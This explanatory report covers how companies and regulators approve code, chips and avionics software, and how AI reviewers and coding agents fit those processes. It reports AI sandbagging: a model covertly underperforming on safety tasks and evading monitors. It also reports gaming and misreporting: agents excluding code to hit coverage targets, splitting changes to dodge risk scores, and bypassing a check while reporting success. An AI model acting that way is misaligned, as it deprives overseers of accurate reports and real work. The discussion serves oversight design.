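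AI reviewers can be good at finding bugs on their own. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model they had trained to criticize code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Today's models are far stronger, and they don't get tired when reviewing a long code change.

Reviewers also usually assume that the author tried to do good work and mentioned any known problems. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work, without saying so, on coding tasks framed as safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

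### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Companies often have one model check another's work and treat agreement as evidence that the work is correct. That evidence is weaker when the models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

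Upgrading to better models can still reduce the number of faults that reviews miss, even if the models' errors are more correlated and a second reviewer adds less. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and two newer models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. Then 8.8% of faults get past both older models, and only 3.1% get past both newer ones. But the second older model catches 56% of the faults that the first one missed, while the second newer model catches only 38%.

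Using models from different companies is the obvious remedy. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

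Gorbett and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they asked 15 open-weight models to judge whether statements were true. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether the pair shared a family. The models made short factual judgements with their reasoning switched off, so the results may be weak evidence about an agent that can run code and test its suspicions.

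Overall, the evidence favors choosing a reviewer first for accuracy and second for being a different developer's model. Giving the reviewer something the author didn't have, such as the original requirement or the ability to run the program on real data, might help more than either, because a different model can still be misled by a mistake in the specification.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give a model a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. A team could ask an AI reviewer, in separate sessions, whether a change preserves some behavior and whether it breaks that behavior. The check can't find every shared error, because a model that rejects the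 true statement and accepts the false one is still consistent.

### Approving low-risk changes automatically

A company with more changes than its reviewers can handle may decide that some don't need human review. Meta has developed models that predict how likely a change is to cause a serious incident. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested these models on past changes. Holding back the 5% of changes that a simple statistical model ranked as riskiest would have caught 18.7% of serious incidents. Holding back the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%, and a language model did slightly better.

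Meta built these scores to decide which changes to hold back at sensitive times. The half of changes scored as safer still caused about 15% of the serious incidents, so a company that used the scores to approve that half without review would not review the changes behind those incidents. The models also learned from past changes, most of which people presumably wrote, and agents may fail in other ways. An agent could also lower its risk scores unintentionally by splitting one dangerous change into ten small ones that each look harmless.

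Cursor's automatic approvals already work this way, and a second vendor has since documented a similar arrangement. Of the other three tools that Farrag and Saber examined, two require a person to act before a merge and one only recommends a check.

Automatic approval fits Romanchuk and Bondar's second way out, in which someone answers for a batch. The person who sets the threshold can understand the rule and measure how often it goes wrong, even though she can't understand each change. Suppose she has experts fully review 300 automatically approved changes, chosen at random, and they find no serious fault. She can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes have a serious fault those experts would recognize. If the tool approves 10,000 changes a month, up to 100 could still be faulty. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the company can detect and undo them,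 but she can at least give a forum a number and defend it.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Other companies might respond to AI-related failures by adding a reviewer. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about a series of outages, some connected to AI coding tools. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'Proceed with caution'* that the newspaper cited internal documents that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

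Amazon disputed much of this. It said the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The accounts of the incidents may conflict less than they seem to, since AI can contribute to an outage without writing code, for instance by giving an engineer bad advice. The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile, unless Amazon considered the rule and then dropped it.

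A rule like the one the newspaper described could help if the senior engineers knew the code and had time to read it. The Microsoft figures suggest that familiarity with the files matters a great deal, and a senior engineer from another part of the company may not have it. She would probably also be the busiest person on the team. Before adopting such a rule, a company should compare the number of AI-assisted changes its junior engineers submit each week with the number its senior engineers can read.

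## Deciding that a chip is ready to manufacture

After a chip company sends a design to the factory, a step engineers call taping out, its mistakes are much harder to fix than a software company's. A software company that adopts a bad approval rule can change it a month later and repair most of the damage. The manager who approves the tape-out relies on evidence that each block works, that the blocks work together and that the factory can make the chip. Companies usually keep this evidence secret, but one project publishes much of it.

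### OpenTitan's stages

OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs security chips, which a computer can use to check that nobody has tampered with its startup software. Its engineers track the design and the verification of each block separately:

| Stage | Design (D) | Verification (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers are still writing the code. | Engineers are still building the test setup. |
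| 1 | The block can do its main job. | Reviewers have agreed on a test plan, and a basic test passes. |
| 2 | The block has all its features, and the team accepts no new ones. | All planned tests exist, and over 90% of nightly runs pass. |
| 2S | The block has all its defenses against attack. | Tests of those defenses pass. |
| 3 | Engineers have fixed all known bugs and reviewed the waivers. | Every test passes, and coverage is 100%, apart from waivers. |

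In OpenTitan, the engineer who maintains a block's design or tests proposes moving it to the next stage. She edits the text file that records the stage, and she explains how the block meets the criteria. Other contributors can challenge the change before it takes effect. This is sensible because she knows the block best and has to defend her claim in public, but it depends on someone taking the trouble to challenge her.

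Some criteria require other people to review the work. OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist* requires an independent designer to review the code before a block reaches D3. The test plan's reviewers should include, where relevant, the designer, one or two other verification engineers, a software engineer, the chip's architect and a security architect.

After D3 and V3, the project's Technical Committee decides whether to sign off the block. According to OpenTitan's *Project Governance*, all gold and silver members have equal representation on the committee. Proposals must be open for review for at least a week, and the committee can then accept, reject or postpone them, or require revisions. The committee can also appoint people to examine the code. Its approval freezes the block and records the exact version. If somebody finds a bug later, the block returns to development and needs a new sign-off.

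### What the coverage numbers measure

Engineers use two kinds of coverage to judge whether they have tested a block enough. Code coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised, including which lines ran and which signals switched from 0 to 1 and back. For functional coverage, engineers write a list of situations and measure how many have occurred in a test.

Suppose a block accepts keys of five lengths and messages of four kinds: empty, short, long and interrupted. Key length and message kind are two coverage points, with nine values in total. Their cross is the set of 20 combinations, one of which is an interrupted message with the longest key. Tests can easily cover all nine values and still miss a combination that fails.

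OpenTitan's documents give different figures for the functional coverage a block needs for V2. The description of the stages requires 90%, but the checklist requires 70%. An earlier version of the *Signoff Checklist* required 100% of coverage points and 75% of crosses, which would be all nine values and 15 of the 20 combinations in the example. An outsider who sees the label "V2" therefore needs to know which criteria the engineers used. All three documents require 90% code coverage at V2 and 100% code and functional coverage at V3. Both versions of the checklist also require at least a week of nightly runs without a failure before V3.

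Engineers call the work of reaching these targets coverage closure. For each gap, they either write a test or explain why they don't need one. In a presentation on sign-off at the chip designer Arm, Chattar (2020) gave a target of 95% for line and branch coverage, with "100% explained". This is more useful than a target of 100% coverage because it draws attention to the explanations. At the chipmaker Infineon, Blackmore (2020) counted functional coverage only from tests that passed. Otherwise, a test could reach a situation, fail, and still raise the score.

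Engineers often explain a gap in test coverage by saying that the code can never run. Tools can prove this, but only under their assumptions. OpenTitan requires engineers to regenerate and review coverage exclusions based on such proofs after they finish the security tests. Those tests inject faults, as an attacker might, and can trigger defenses that a tool had classified as unreachable.

### The record of one block

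OpenTitan's HMAC block calculates a short code from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can use the code to check that nobody has altered the message. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist* names three reviewers who signed off the design at D3 on 21 February 2025 and two who signed off the verification at V3 on 3 April. One person signed off both, so the two sign-offs were not fully independent.

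The HMAC record includes a waiver for a check on clock crossings. Parts of a chip often run on different clocks, and a signal that passes between them may change just as the receiving register reads it. The register can then take an unpredictable time to settle on 0 or 1. Engineers prevent most such failures by passing the signal through extra registers, and a tool checks for places where those registers are missing. Ordinary simulation often fails to catch these mistakes because it doesn't model the unpredictable delay.

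HMAC's engineers waived the setup of this check at D2. They wrote that no procedure existed for running it on a single block and that they were leaving it to the sign-off of the whole chip. Their explanation is reasonable, and the risk was probably small because the record also suggests that HMAC has no clock crossings of its own. But the D3 entry for the completed check reads only "N/A", with no link to a chip-level result, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out whether the chip-level check took place.

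Two other entries are effectively waivers. V3 requires engineers to close every bug report and remove every "TODO" comment, a programmer's note about unfinished work. In the OpenTitan record, the engineers marked both items "Done" but disclosed in the notes that some bug reports and TODOs remained, saying that verification didn't depend on them. They may well have been right about that, but a manager who counted only the entries marked "Waived" would have missed both exceptions.

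Anyone can also look up OpenTitan's nightly test results, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The dashboard run by lowRISC, the nonprofit company that hosts the project, shows all 694 HMAC test runs passing, with 99.2% code coverage and 99.8% functional coverage. The uncovered remainder could be waived items or code that engineers added after the sign-off.

### How waivers pile up

Each waiver may be harmless on its own, but a chip can have thousands. If 40 blocks have 50 waivers each, a committee that sets aside two hours for them has 3.6 seconds per waiver. It will probably approve most of them unread, which is the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

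Waivers can also depend on each other. Suppose one block sends data to another, which has room for eight items. The receiving team waives the test for a ninth item because the sender is supposed to stop at eight. The sending team finds that its block occasionally sends nine, and waives the failure because it believes the receiver can handle the extra item. A reviewer who reads either waiver alone might accept it, but together they let the chip lose data.

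The OpenTitan records contain a milder version of this problem. OpenTitan's *Ibex Processor Core Checklist*, for a processor, and *OTBN Checklist*, for a cryptographic arithmetic block, have the same clock-crossing waiver as HMAC, for the same reason. All three blocks therefore depend on one chip-level check, and its owner has to know that the block teams are relying on it. Sorting waivers by the assumption behind them would let somebody check each assumption once for the whole chip.

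Some entries are too vague to be much use. The Ibex record marks an item for code checks "Done", with a note that engineers had created waivers but not finalized them. OpenTitan's *Hardware* page has a more useful note on its I2C block, which communicates over a two-wire connection. The page lists the block at V2S, with the warning that verification broadly excludes features for using several controllers on the same connection, so a company that needs those features knows it must test them.

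Records can also fall behind the work. The OTBN record marks every V2 item "Not Started", yet the later V2S items are "Done", including a review dated October 2022. The engineers presumably did much of the V2 work, since the dashboard shows hundreds of test runs, but the record doesn't show who checked it. The OpenTitan page lists another block, adc_ctrl, at V2S, while the lowRISC dashboard shows only 58.4% of its test runs passing and 13.6% functional coverage. A later change may have broken the tests, or the two pages may describe different versions, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone signed falsely. Before relying on an old sign-off, a manager should rerun the tests on the version she plans to manufacture.

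### From signed blocks to a chip

Working blocks don't guarantee a working chip, so OpenTitan also puts the assembled design through the D and V stages. Under its *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, engineers freeze the code, except for bug fixes, once they have finished the clock-crossing checks and every block and the whole chip have reached D3 and at least V2. For the final release, the blocks and the chip must all reach D3 and V3, and the committee must sign off every block. After that, engineers can make only small, individually approved corrections.

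Project leaders can change these rules, and practice seems to differ from them. The OpenTitan page lists many blocks at D2S and V2S, but shows the committee's final sign-off for only three versions, all early. Even the HMAC version at D3 and V3 is still listed as in development. Perhaps the committee rarely gives final sign-off, or perhaps nobody updates the page.

OpenTitan's last milestone before manufacture is a tape-out checklist, which is confidential by default. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence for each block but not the decision to manufacture the chip. The companies paying for the chip may see the whole record, and they have the most to lose if it is wrong.

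### Physical checks and the foundry

The block records mostly concern the code that describes the circuit. Before manufacture, engineers also have to check the layout made from that code. Equivalence checking shows that the logic gates still match the code, and other tools then examine the gates' timing and physical shapes.

Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path between two registers. A chip that runs at 1 gigahertz has 1,000 picoseconds between clock ticks. If a signal takes 930 picoseconds to arrive and must be steady for 40 picoseconds before the tick, the path has 30 picoseconds to spare. A longer wire that adds 50 picoseconds would make it fail by 20. The company could still sell that chip at a lower speed. But a signal can also arrive too early and overwrite the previous value before the register has captured it. Slowing the clock doesn't fix this, because the same tick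 sends the new value and captures the previous one.

Engineers repeat the analysis for hot and cold chips, high and low voltages, and fast and slow transistors. They also tell the tool to ignore paths that never need to run at full speed. These exceptions deserve as much scrutiny as waivers, since one wrong exception can keep a real failure out of the report.

Design-rule checks confirm that the factory can print the layout, and the layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the layout contains the intended circuit. Engineers also check that the voltage doesn't drop too far when many transistors switch at once.

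The foundry, the company that makes the chip, supplies the design rules and the transistor models that the tools use. It usually runs the design-rule checks again on the finished layout. If the customer wants to break a rule, the foundry must agree, because only the foundry knows how much margin its process has. After manufacture, the foundry measures test structures on the wafers to show that the transistors meet the agreed limits.

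But the foundry doesn't check whether the design does what the customer wants. If the wafers meet the limits but the chip gives wrong answers, the customer normally pays for a new version.

### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel manufactured its own chips, so it paid for both the design and the replacements when its Pentium processor turned out to divide incorrectly. The processor calculated a quotient one digit at a time, looking up each digit in a table. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Most divisions still came out right, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

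Random tests were unlikely to find the mistake. Intel estimated that it affected one in nine billion random divisions, so a million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of hitting it. Code coverage wouldn't have helped much either, because the division circuit ran normally but read the wrong number. A functional coverage list with an item for every entry the table should have contained could have exposed the mistake. But if engineers had made the list from the entries actually in the table, they could have reached 100% coverage without noticing that five were missing.

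Coverage measures how much of the code or the list the tests have reached. Its main limitation is that it can't account for a behavior that nobody wrote down. The blog post *Coverage closure isn't done when the number hits 100%* (2026) describes chips that had full functional coverage and still came back from the factory with bugs that seemed predictable afterwards. It is only one engineer's account, but the Pentium shows how this can happen. Blackmore's verification targets also included guessing likely errors from experience, which can catch some omissions. For arithmetic, a formal proof can cover every possible pair of numbers, and Intel used such proofs much more in later years.

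Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed the wrong answers in 1994 while doing research on prime numbers. Intel had already found the bug and planned to fix it in later chips without telling customers. When Nicely's discovery became public, Intel argued that an ordinary spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, and offered replacements only to people who could show they needed them. IBM disputed the estimate and stopped shipping computers with the chip. In December, Intel gave in and offered a replacement to anyone who asked, and it took a charge of $475 million.

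Intel covered the financial cost, but customers also lost time checking their work and replacing processors. Intel's more serious failure of accountability came after the sign-off, when it decided that customers didn't need to know about the bug. An engineer can reasonably waive a rare bug, but the chip's users may disagree that it is harmless.

### How often the first chip works

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents working on chips had first-silicon success, meaning that they didn't need another version before production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The study had 604 respondents, of whom 320 worked on chips and the rest on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

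If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would run from roughly 3% to 8%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But the participants weren't a random sample, and an unusually large number worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably harder to get right than most chips.

Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, warns that the study doesn't establish a cause. Mistakes in logic and function are still a major reason for new versions, but respondents also reported problems with firmware, security, power and timing. Comparisons with earlier decades need care because Siemens EDA and its partner, Wilson Research Group, changed their recruitment method in 2024. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it benefits if chip companies worry about these results. The results still count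 as evidence, but an independent survey would be useful.

Some companies send an early chip to the factory partly to learn what is wrong with it, so a second version doesn't always mean that somebody approved the first one carelessly. The approver should record what the chip is for. Known bugs may be acceptable in a chip that will stay in the laboratory, but their waivers need another review before the company sells the design.

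### Chips designed with AI

In the Siemens and Wilson Research survey, 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% used it across the whole flow. Most teams seem to use AI for particular tasks, such as writing tests or investigating failures, while engineers still connect the steps.

In early 2026 the startup Verkor described an AI agent that designed a small processor core, VerCore, from a 219-word description. In 12 hours, the agent wrote the code, tested it and produced a layout that met its timing target at 1.48 gigahertz. The tests compared the core's simulated behavior with a reference model of RISC-V, the open instruction set it uses.

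Nobody had to approve that version for manufacture. The layout used an academic set of design rules that imitates a 7-nanometer process but doesn't belong to any foundry. The result shows that an agent can turn a short description into a finished layout, but no foundry had examined the layout and no company had risked the price of a set of masks on it.

An earlier project did reach a factory. In 2023, researchers at New York University had GPT-4 write the code for a tiny 8-bit processor in conversation with an experienced engineer. They chose to have it made on a cheap shared run, where many small designs split the cost. They could accept a weaker review than a company making an advanced chip could, because a failure would have cost them little.

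A good reference model like VerCore's is valuable for a commercial chip because the agent didn't write it. An instruction set has precise public specifications and well-tested models. Most blocks on a chip have neither, and an agent that leaves the same behavior out of its specification, design and coverage list can still report 100% coverage. An agent told to reach 100% might also exclude difficult code as unreachable, so a separate tool should prove that the code is unreachable where possible.

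OpenTitan's rules still require human review and a maintainer's approval for every change. If agents start producing blocks faster than people can read them, reviewers could prioritize the test plan and the waivers, which are much shorter than the code. The software engineers and security architects who review the plan have the best chance of noticing a missing behavior. They need to look for gaps before the agent starts filling in the coverage report, because a column of finished items will make the plan look complete.

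## Approving software for aircraft

A chip company decides for itself how much evidence it needs before taping out, and it pays for most of its own mistakes. An aircraft maker's mistakes can kill passengers who had no say in the decision, so a regulator also has to accept the evidence. Regulators ask for more evidence where a failure could do more harm, so that makers don't have to spend years testing the software in the coffee machines.

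### From a hazard to a level

Engineers start with a hazard assessment, usually before anyone writes code. They list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working, worked at the wrong moment or gave false information, and whether the pilots would notice. If the ground spoilers fail to rise after landing, the aircraft needs more runway, but if they rise shortly before landing, the wings lose lift and the aircraft may hit the ground hard enough to kill everyone on board. Software that could cause such a crash gets level A, the strictest of five levels, even though its other failures would do less harm.

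| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
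| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show, such as that the code complies with the low-level requirements. Level A adds two objectives to those at level B, the strictest coverage measure and a check on any machine code that engineers can't trace back to the source code. The other main difference is that about ten checks that authors may do themselves at level B need another person at level A. At level C, the five objectives that require a separate checker all concern quality assurance, or whether the team followed its own plans, so a programmer may verify her own code.

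US aircraft makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to get it but doesn't require the standard. A company that chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level, so it can't make up for missing traceability with extra testing.

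Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will break, but software doesn't wear out, and running one program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. In a tutorial published by NASA, Hayhurst (2001) concedes that nobody has been able to define objective test measures of software quality. The objectives are a substitute for such measures. Level A means the developer did a great deal of checking, but it isn't an estimate of how often the software will fail.

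Under ARP4754B, companies can sometimes avoid level A by developing two parts independently, each to level B, if a catastrophe can happen only when both fail. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes without discussing the task, so an assessor should ask what the teams that built the two parts had in common.

The assessment can also be wrong. If engineers underestimate the harm a failure could cause, as Boeing did with MCAS, the developer can meet every objective for the assigned level and still have done too little.

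### Four tests instead of eight

DO-178C requires different kinds of code coverage at different levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose the spoiler software gets a second way to detect a landing, for crosswinds that put one wheel down first. It should extend the spoilers if (A and B) or C, where A means that the left landing gear carries weight, B means that the right one does, and C means that the wheels are spinning fast. Three conditions have eight combinations, but these four tests are enough for MC/DC:

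| Test | A: weight on left | B: weight on right | C: wheels spinning | Extend spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 for C. At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But if a programmer forgot the right landing gear and wrote "A or C", the code would pass both tests and fail test 3.

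The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, gives the minimum for N conditions as N + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination. A looser form, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change between two tests if they can't affect the result. It can need as few as 2√N tests, rounded up, or seven for ten conditions. The strict form doesn't work when a condition appears twice in one decision, because changing one appearance also changes the other. This is rarely a problem in practice. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) cites a finding that 99.7% of conditions in large avionics systems are in decisions without such repeats.

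Code with full MC/DC can still be wrong. Suppose the programmer writes "exclusive or" instead of "or", so that the spoilers extend if exactly one of "A and B" and C is true. All four tests still pass, and coverage is 100%. But in an ordinary landing both landing gears carry weight and the wheels are spinning, so the spoilers stay down.

DO-178C has engineers write tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards, because a tester who starts from the requirements will almost certainly try an ordinary landing. Hayhurst objects to the phrase "MC/DC testing" because coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. When the tests leave some code unexercised, engineers have to find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote code nobody asked for. The last case worries regulators most, because tests based on requirements can't be expected to find functions that no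 requirement mentions.

A coding agent that works toward the coverage figure reverses this order. *EQ-Robin* (2025), a paper on generating such tests automatically, warns that tests aimed at coverage can fit the metric too closely. An agent told to reach 100% coverage could reasonably produce the four tests above and stop.

### Auditors, designees and company units

The FAA approves software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment. On critical projects its auditors typically review the work in four stages: the plans, the development, the testing and the final results. They check a sample of the work. For example, they might choose a few requirements and follow each one to its code and tests. The early audits matter because a bad plan is easy to correct before hundreds of people have followed it.

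People outside the FAA give many approvals on its behalf. Some are individual designees, often engineers employed by the manufacturer, whom the FAA authorizes to approve particular kinds of technical data. *Final Publications*, a list from GAMA, a trade association of aircraft makers, describes an FAA order on how the agency selects, trains, oversees, suspends and dismisses designees.

The FAA can grant large manufacturers a broader power, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit inside the company act on the agency's behalf. Members of Boeing's unit answer to the FAA for their findings, but Boeing pays their salaries.

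The best argument for delegation is that it gives authority to people with the time and knowledge to use it. The engineers who understand a new flight-control system mostly work for the company that designed it, and the FAA couldn't hire enough people to repeat all their work. If it tried, its staff would probably approve many documents they had no time to understand.

But the company that employs the unit's members wants the approval, and every week of delay costs it money. Members can feel pressure to approve even if nobody threatens them, because they see which colleagues get promoted. A regulator that delegates for decades may also lose the engineers who could tell whether a finding was sound, and it would then have to trust the company's unit without good grounds.

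After two 737 MAX crashes, Congress tried to reduce the pressure on company employees who do certification work for the FAA, while still using their expertise. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new member of the units these employees work in, and to assign its own safety staff to advise the units. Companies may not stop members from talking to these advisers. The law forbids supervisors at makers of large airplanes to harass or threaten a member to influence her findings, or to give her other duties that conflict with her FAA work. It also limits what the FAA can delegate until the agency has checked a maker's assumptions about how people will use the design. Makers of large airplanes must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, as the agency's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*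 explains.

These protections work better against open threats than subtle ones. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

### Alternating weeks at Boeing

The FAA can withdraw one delegated power and leave the others in place. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual airplane is safe to operate. It is separate from the type certificate, which approves the design (Aero Corner, *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, 2026).

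The FAA tested Boeing's unit before giving back its power to issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, the agency and the unit issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes in alternate weeks, according to the FAA's *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates* (2025). This also freed FAA inspectors to watch critical assembly work and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that its findings about production quality over eight months had been comparable whether it or Boeing's unit issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing regained full authority for both models on 20 July.

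This was a much better basis for delegation than a promise to improve. Both sides judged airplanes from the same factories over the same months, so a general change in quality would have affected both sets of results. Other regulators, and companies deciding whether to let a tool approve changes, could copy the method.

The FAA's comparison of Boeing's staff with its own inspectors still leaves a good deal of doubt. The FAA's announcement gives no figures and no threshold for "comparable". The two groups are also hard to compare when defects are rare. If each group certified 200 airplanes and one in 100 had a serious defect, each would have about two defective airplanes to find. A group that missed half of the defects would find about one, and chance often produces a difference that small. Boeing's staff also knew about the comparison, so they may have been unusually careful.

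The two sides could also have missed the same defects. The test would be stronger if they separately inspected some of the same airplanes, so that each could find what the other had overlooked.

The comparison also did not test how Boeing's unit approves designs. An inspector checks a finished airplane against an already approved design, so if the approved software contains a fault, every airplane will have that fault and can still pass. Approving a design involves more judgement and a bigger financial stake, so good results in the factory are only weak evidence that the unit approves designs well.

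### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers also delegate work to tools. If a tool replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output, the company has to qualify the tool under a separate standard, DO-330, by showing that it is reliable enough for that job. Companies don't usually qualify the compiler, for example, because they test the program it produces.

How much evidence a tool needs depends on the software's level and on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that writes part of the airborne software can insert an error. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* gives the example of a program that generates code from models. A tool that only checks the software can't insert an error, but it can fail to notice one. DO-178C combines these factors into five tool qualification levels, of which 1 is the strictest:

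| What the tool does | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automates a check, and its results justify skipping other work too | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Automates a check only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-330 began as an adaptation of DO-178. Under DO-330's strictest level, a company that wants to use a code generator's unchecked output in level A software therefore has to develop the generator almost as carefully as the flight software.

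### A language model that writes avionics code

Under these rules, a language model that writes spoiler code counts as a tool that can insert errors. Qualifying it for level A looks infeasible. The company would need to write detailed requirements for the model's behavior and trace its internal workings to them, but the model learned those workings from data and nobody wrote them. Vendors also replace their models every few months, and each new version would need its own qualification evidence.

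The company can instead treat the agent's output as it would treat a programmer's. Nobody qualifies programmers, because other people and tests check their code. The company can leave the agent unqualified too if it checks the agent's code the same way and satisfies every objective for the software's level.

But this removes much of the time the agent saved. If a careful reviewer covers 100 lines an hour, she needs 30 hours to review 3,000 lines that an agent wrote overnight, not counting the requirements or the tests. The company will be tempted to have another model review the code instead of a person. That model would then need qualification too, because people would rely on its output. The required level is only 4 or 5, but the company would still have to show that the model reliably does the check it replaces, and it isn't clear what evidence would be enough for a reviewer that misses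 some faults unpredictably. The company can avoid this difficulty by keeping the human review and using the model as an extra reviewer.

AI also complicates DO-178C's idea of independence. The standard treats a check as independent if someone other than the developer does it, and it allows tools to do the equivalent. If one engineer uses a model to write code and another uses the same model to write tests, they might meet this definition. But the evidence on models' shared mistakes suggests that they would get little of the benefit of an independent check. The standard dates from 2011, when its writers had no reason to consider this case.

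The most promising way around the problem is to qualify a simpler tool that checks the model's work. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some tests. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. A theorem prover then checked the code just as it would check code written by a person. A company could qualify one version of the prover and keep using it as the models change.

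The proofs missed some defects. One encoding program was correct for only one of its possible settings, and another program passed every check even though it mixed up the order of values when deriving a key. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a similar system and calls its proofs only evidence toward approval. A company would still need to validate the requirements, qualify the tools, keep records of its process and have independent people review the whole argument.

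### Rules for AI that writes and AI that flies

Regulators' documents about AI can be confusing because they cover both AI that writes aircraft software and AI that runs on the aircraft. An agent that writes the spoiler software produces ordinary code, which engineers can read, trace and test. Most of the new rules concern the second kind, such as a neural network that recognizes a runway through a camera during flight.

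The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the existing logic of tool qualification to AI that writes software. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that a company relying on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is sensible, but full verification is a demanding requirement when agents produce code faster than people can read it.

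The FAA's position is similar but less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, makes companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they create the documents and code, and states that AI "is not accountable for anything". The FAA thinks language models might eventually do development, testing and traceability more reliably than people, but warns that they can invent things. It made research on this use of language models a high priority because people already make mistakes in the work. It also planned a policy asking companies to disclose early on that they use AI, including to prepare documents, with a draft due by the end of 2024. It doesn't seem to have published a final policy on AI-written code since.

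Both agencies accept that existing methods aren't enough for AI in aircraft. The FAA explains that engineers can't trace a trained network's thousands of weights to requirements, so they can't follow the aircraft's functions down to the code as they usually would. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It gives learning AI a lower priority because each flight could alter the approved system. The FAA wants companies to start with uses where a failure would do little harm.

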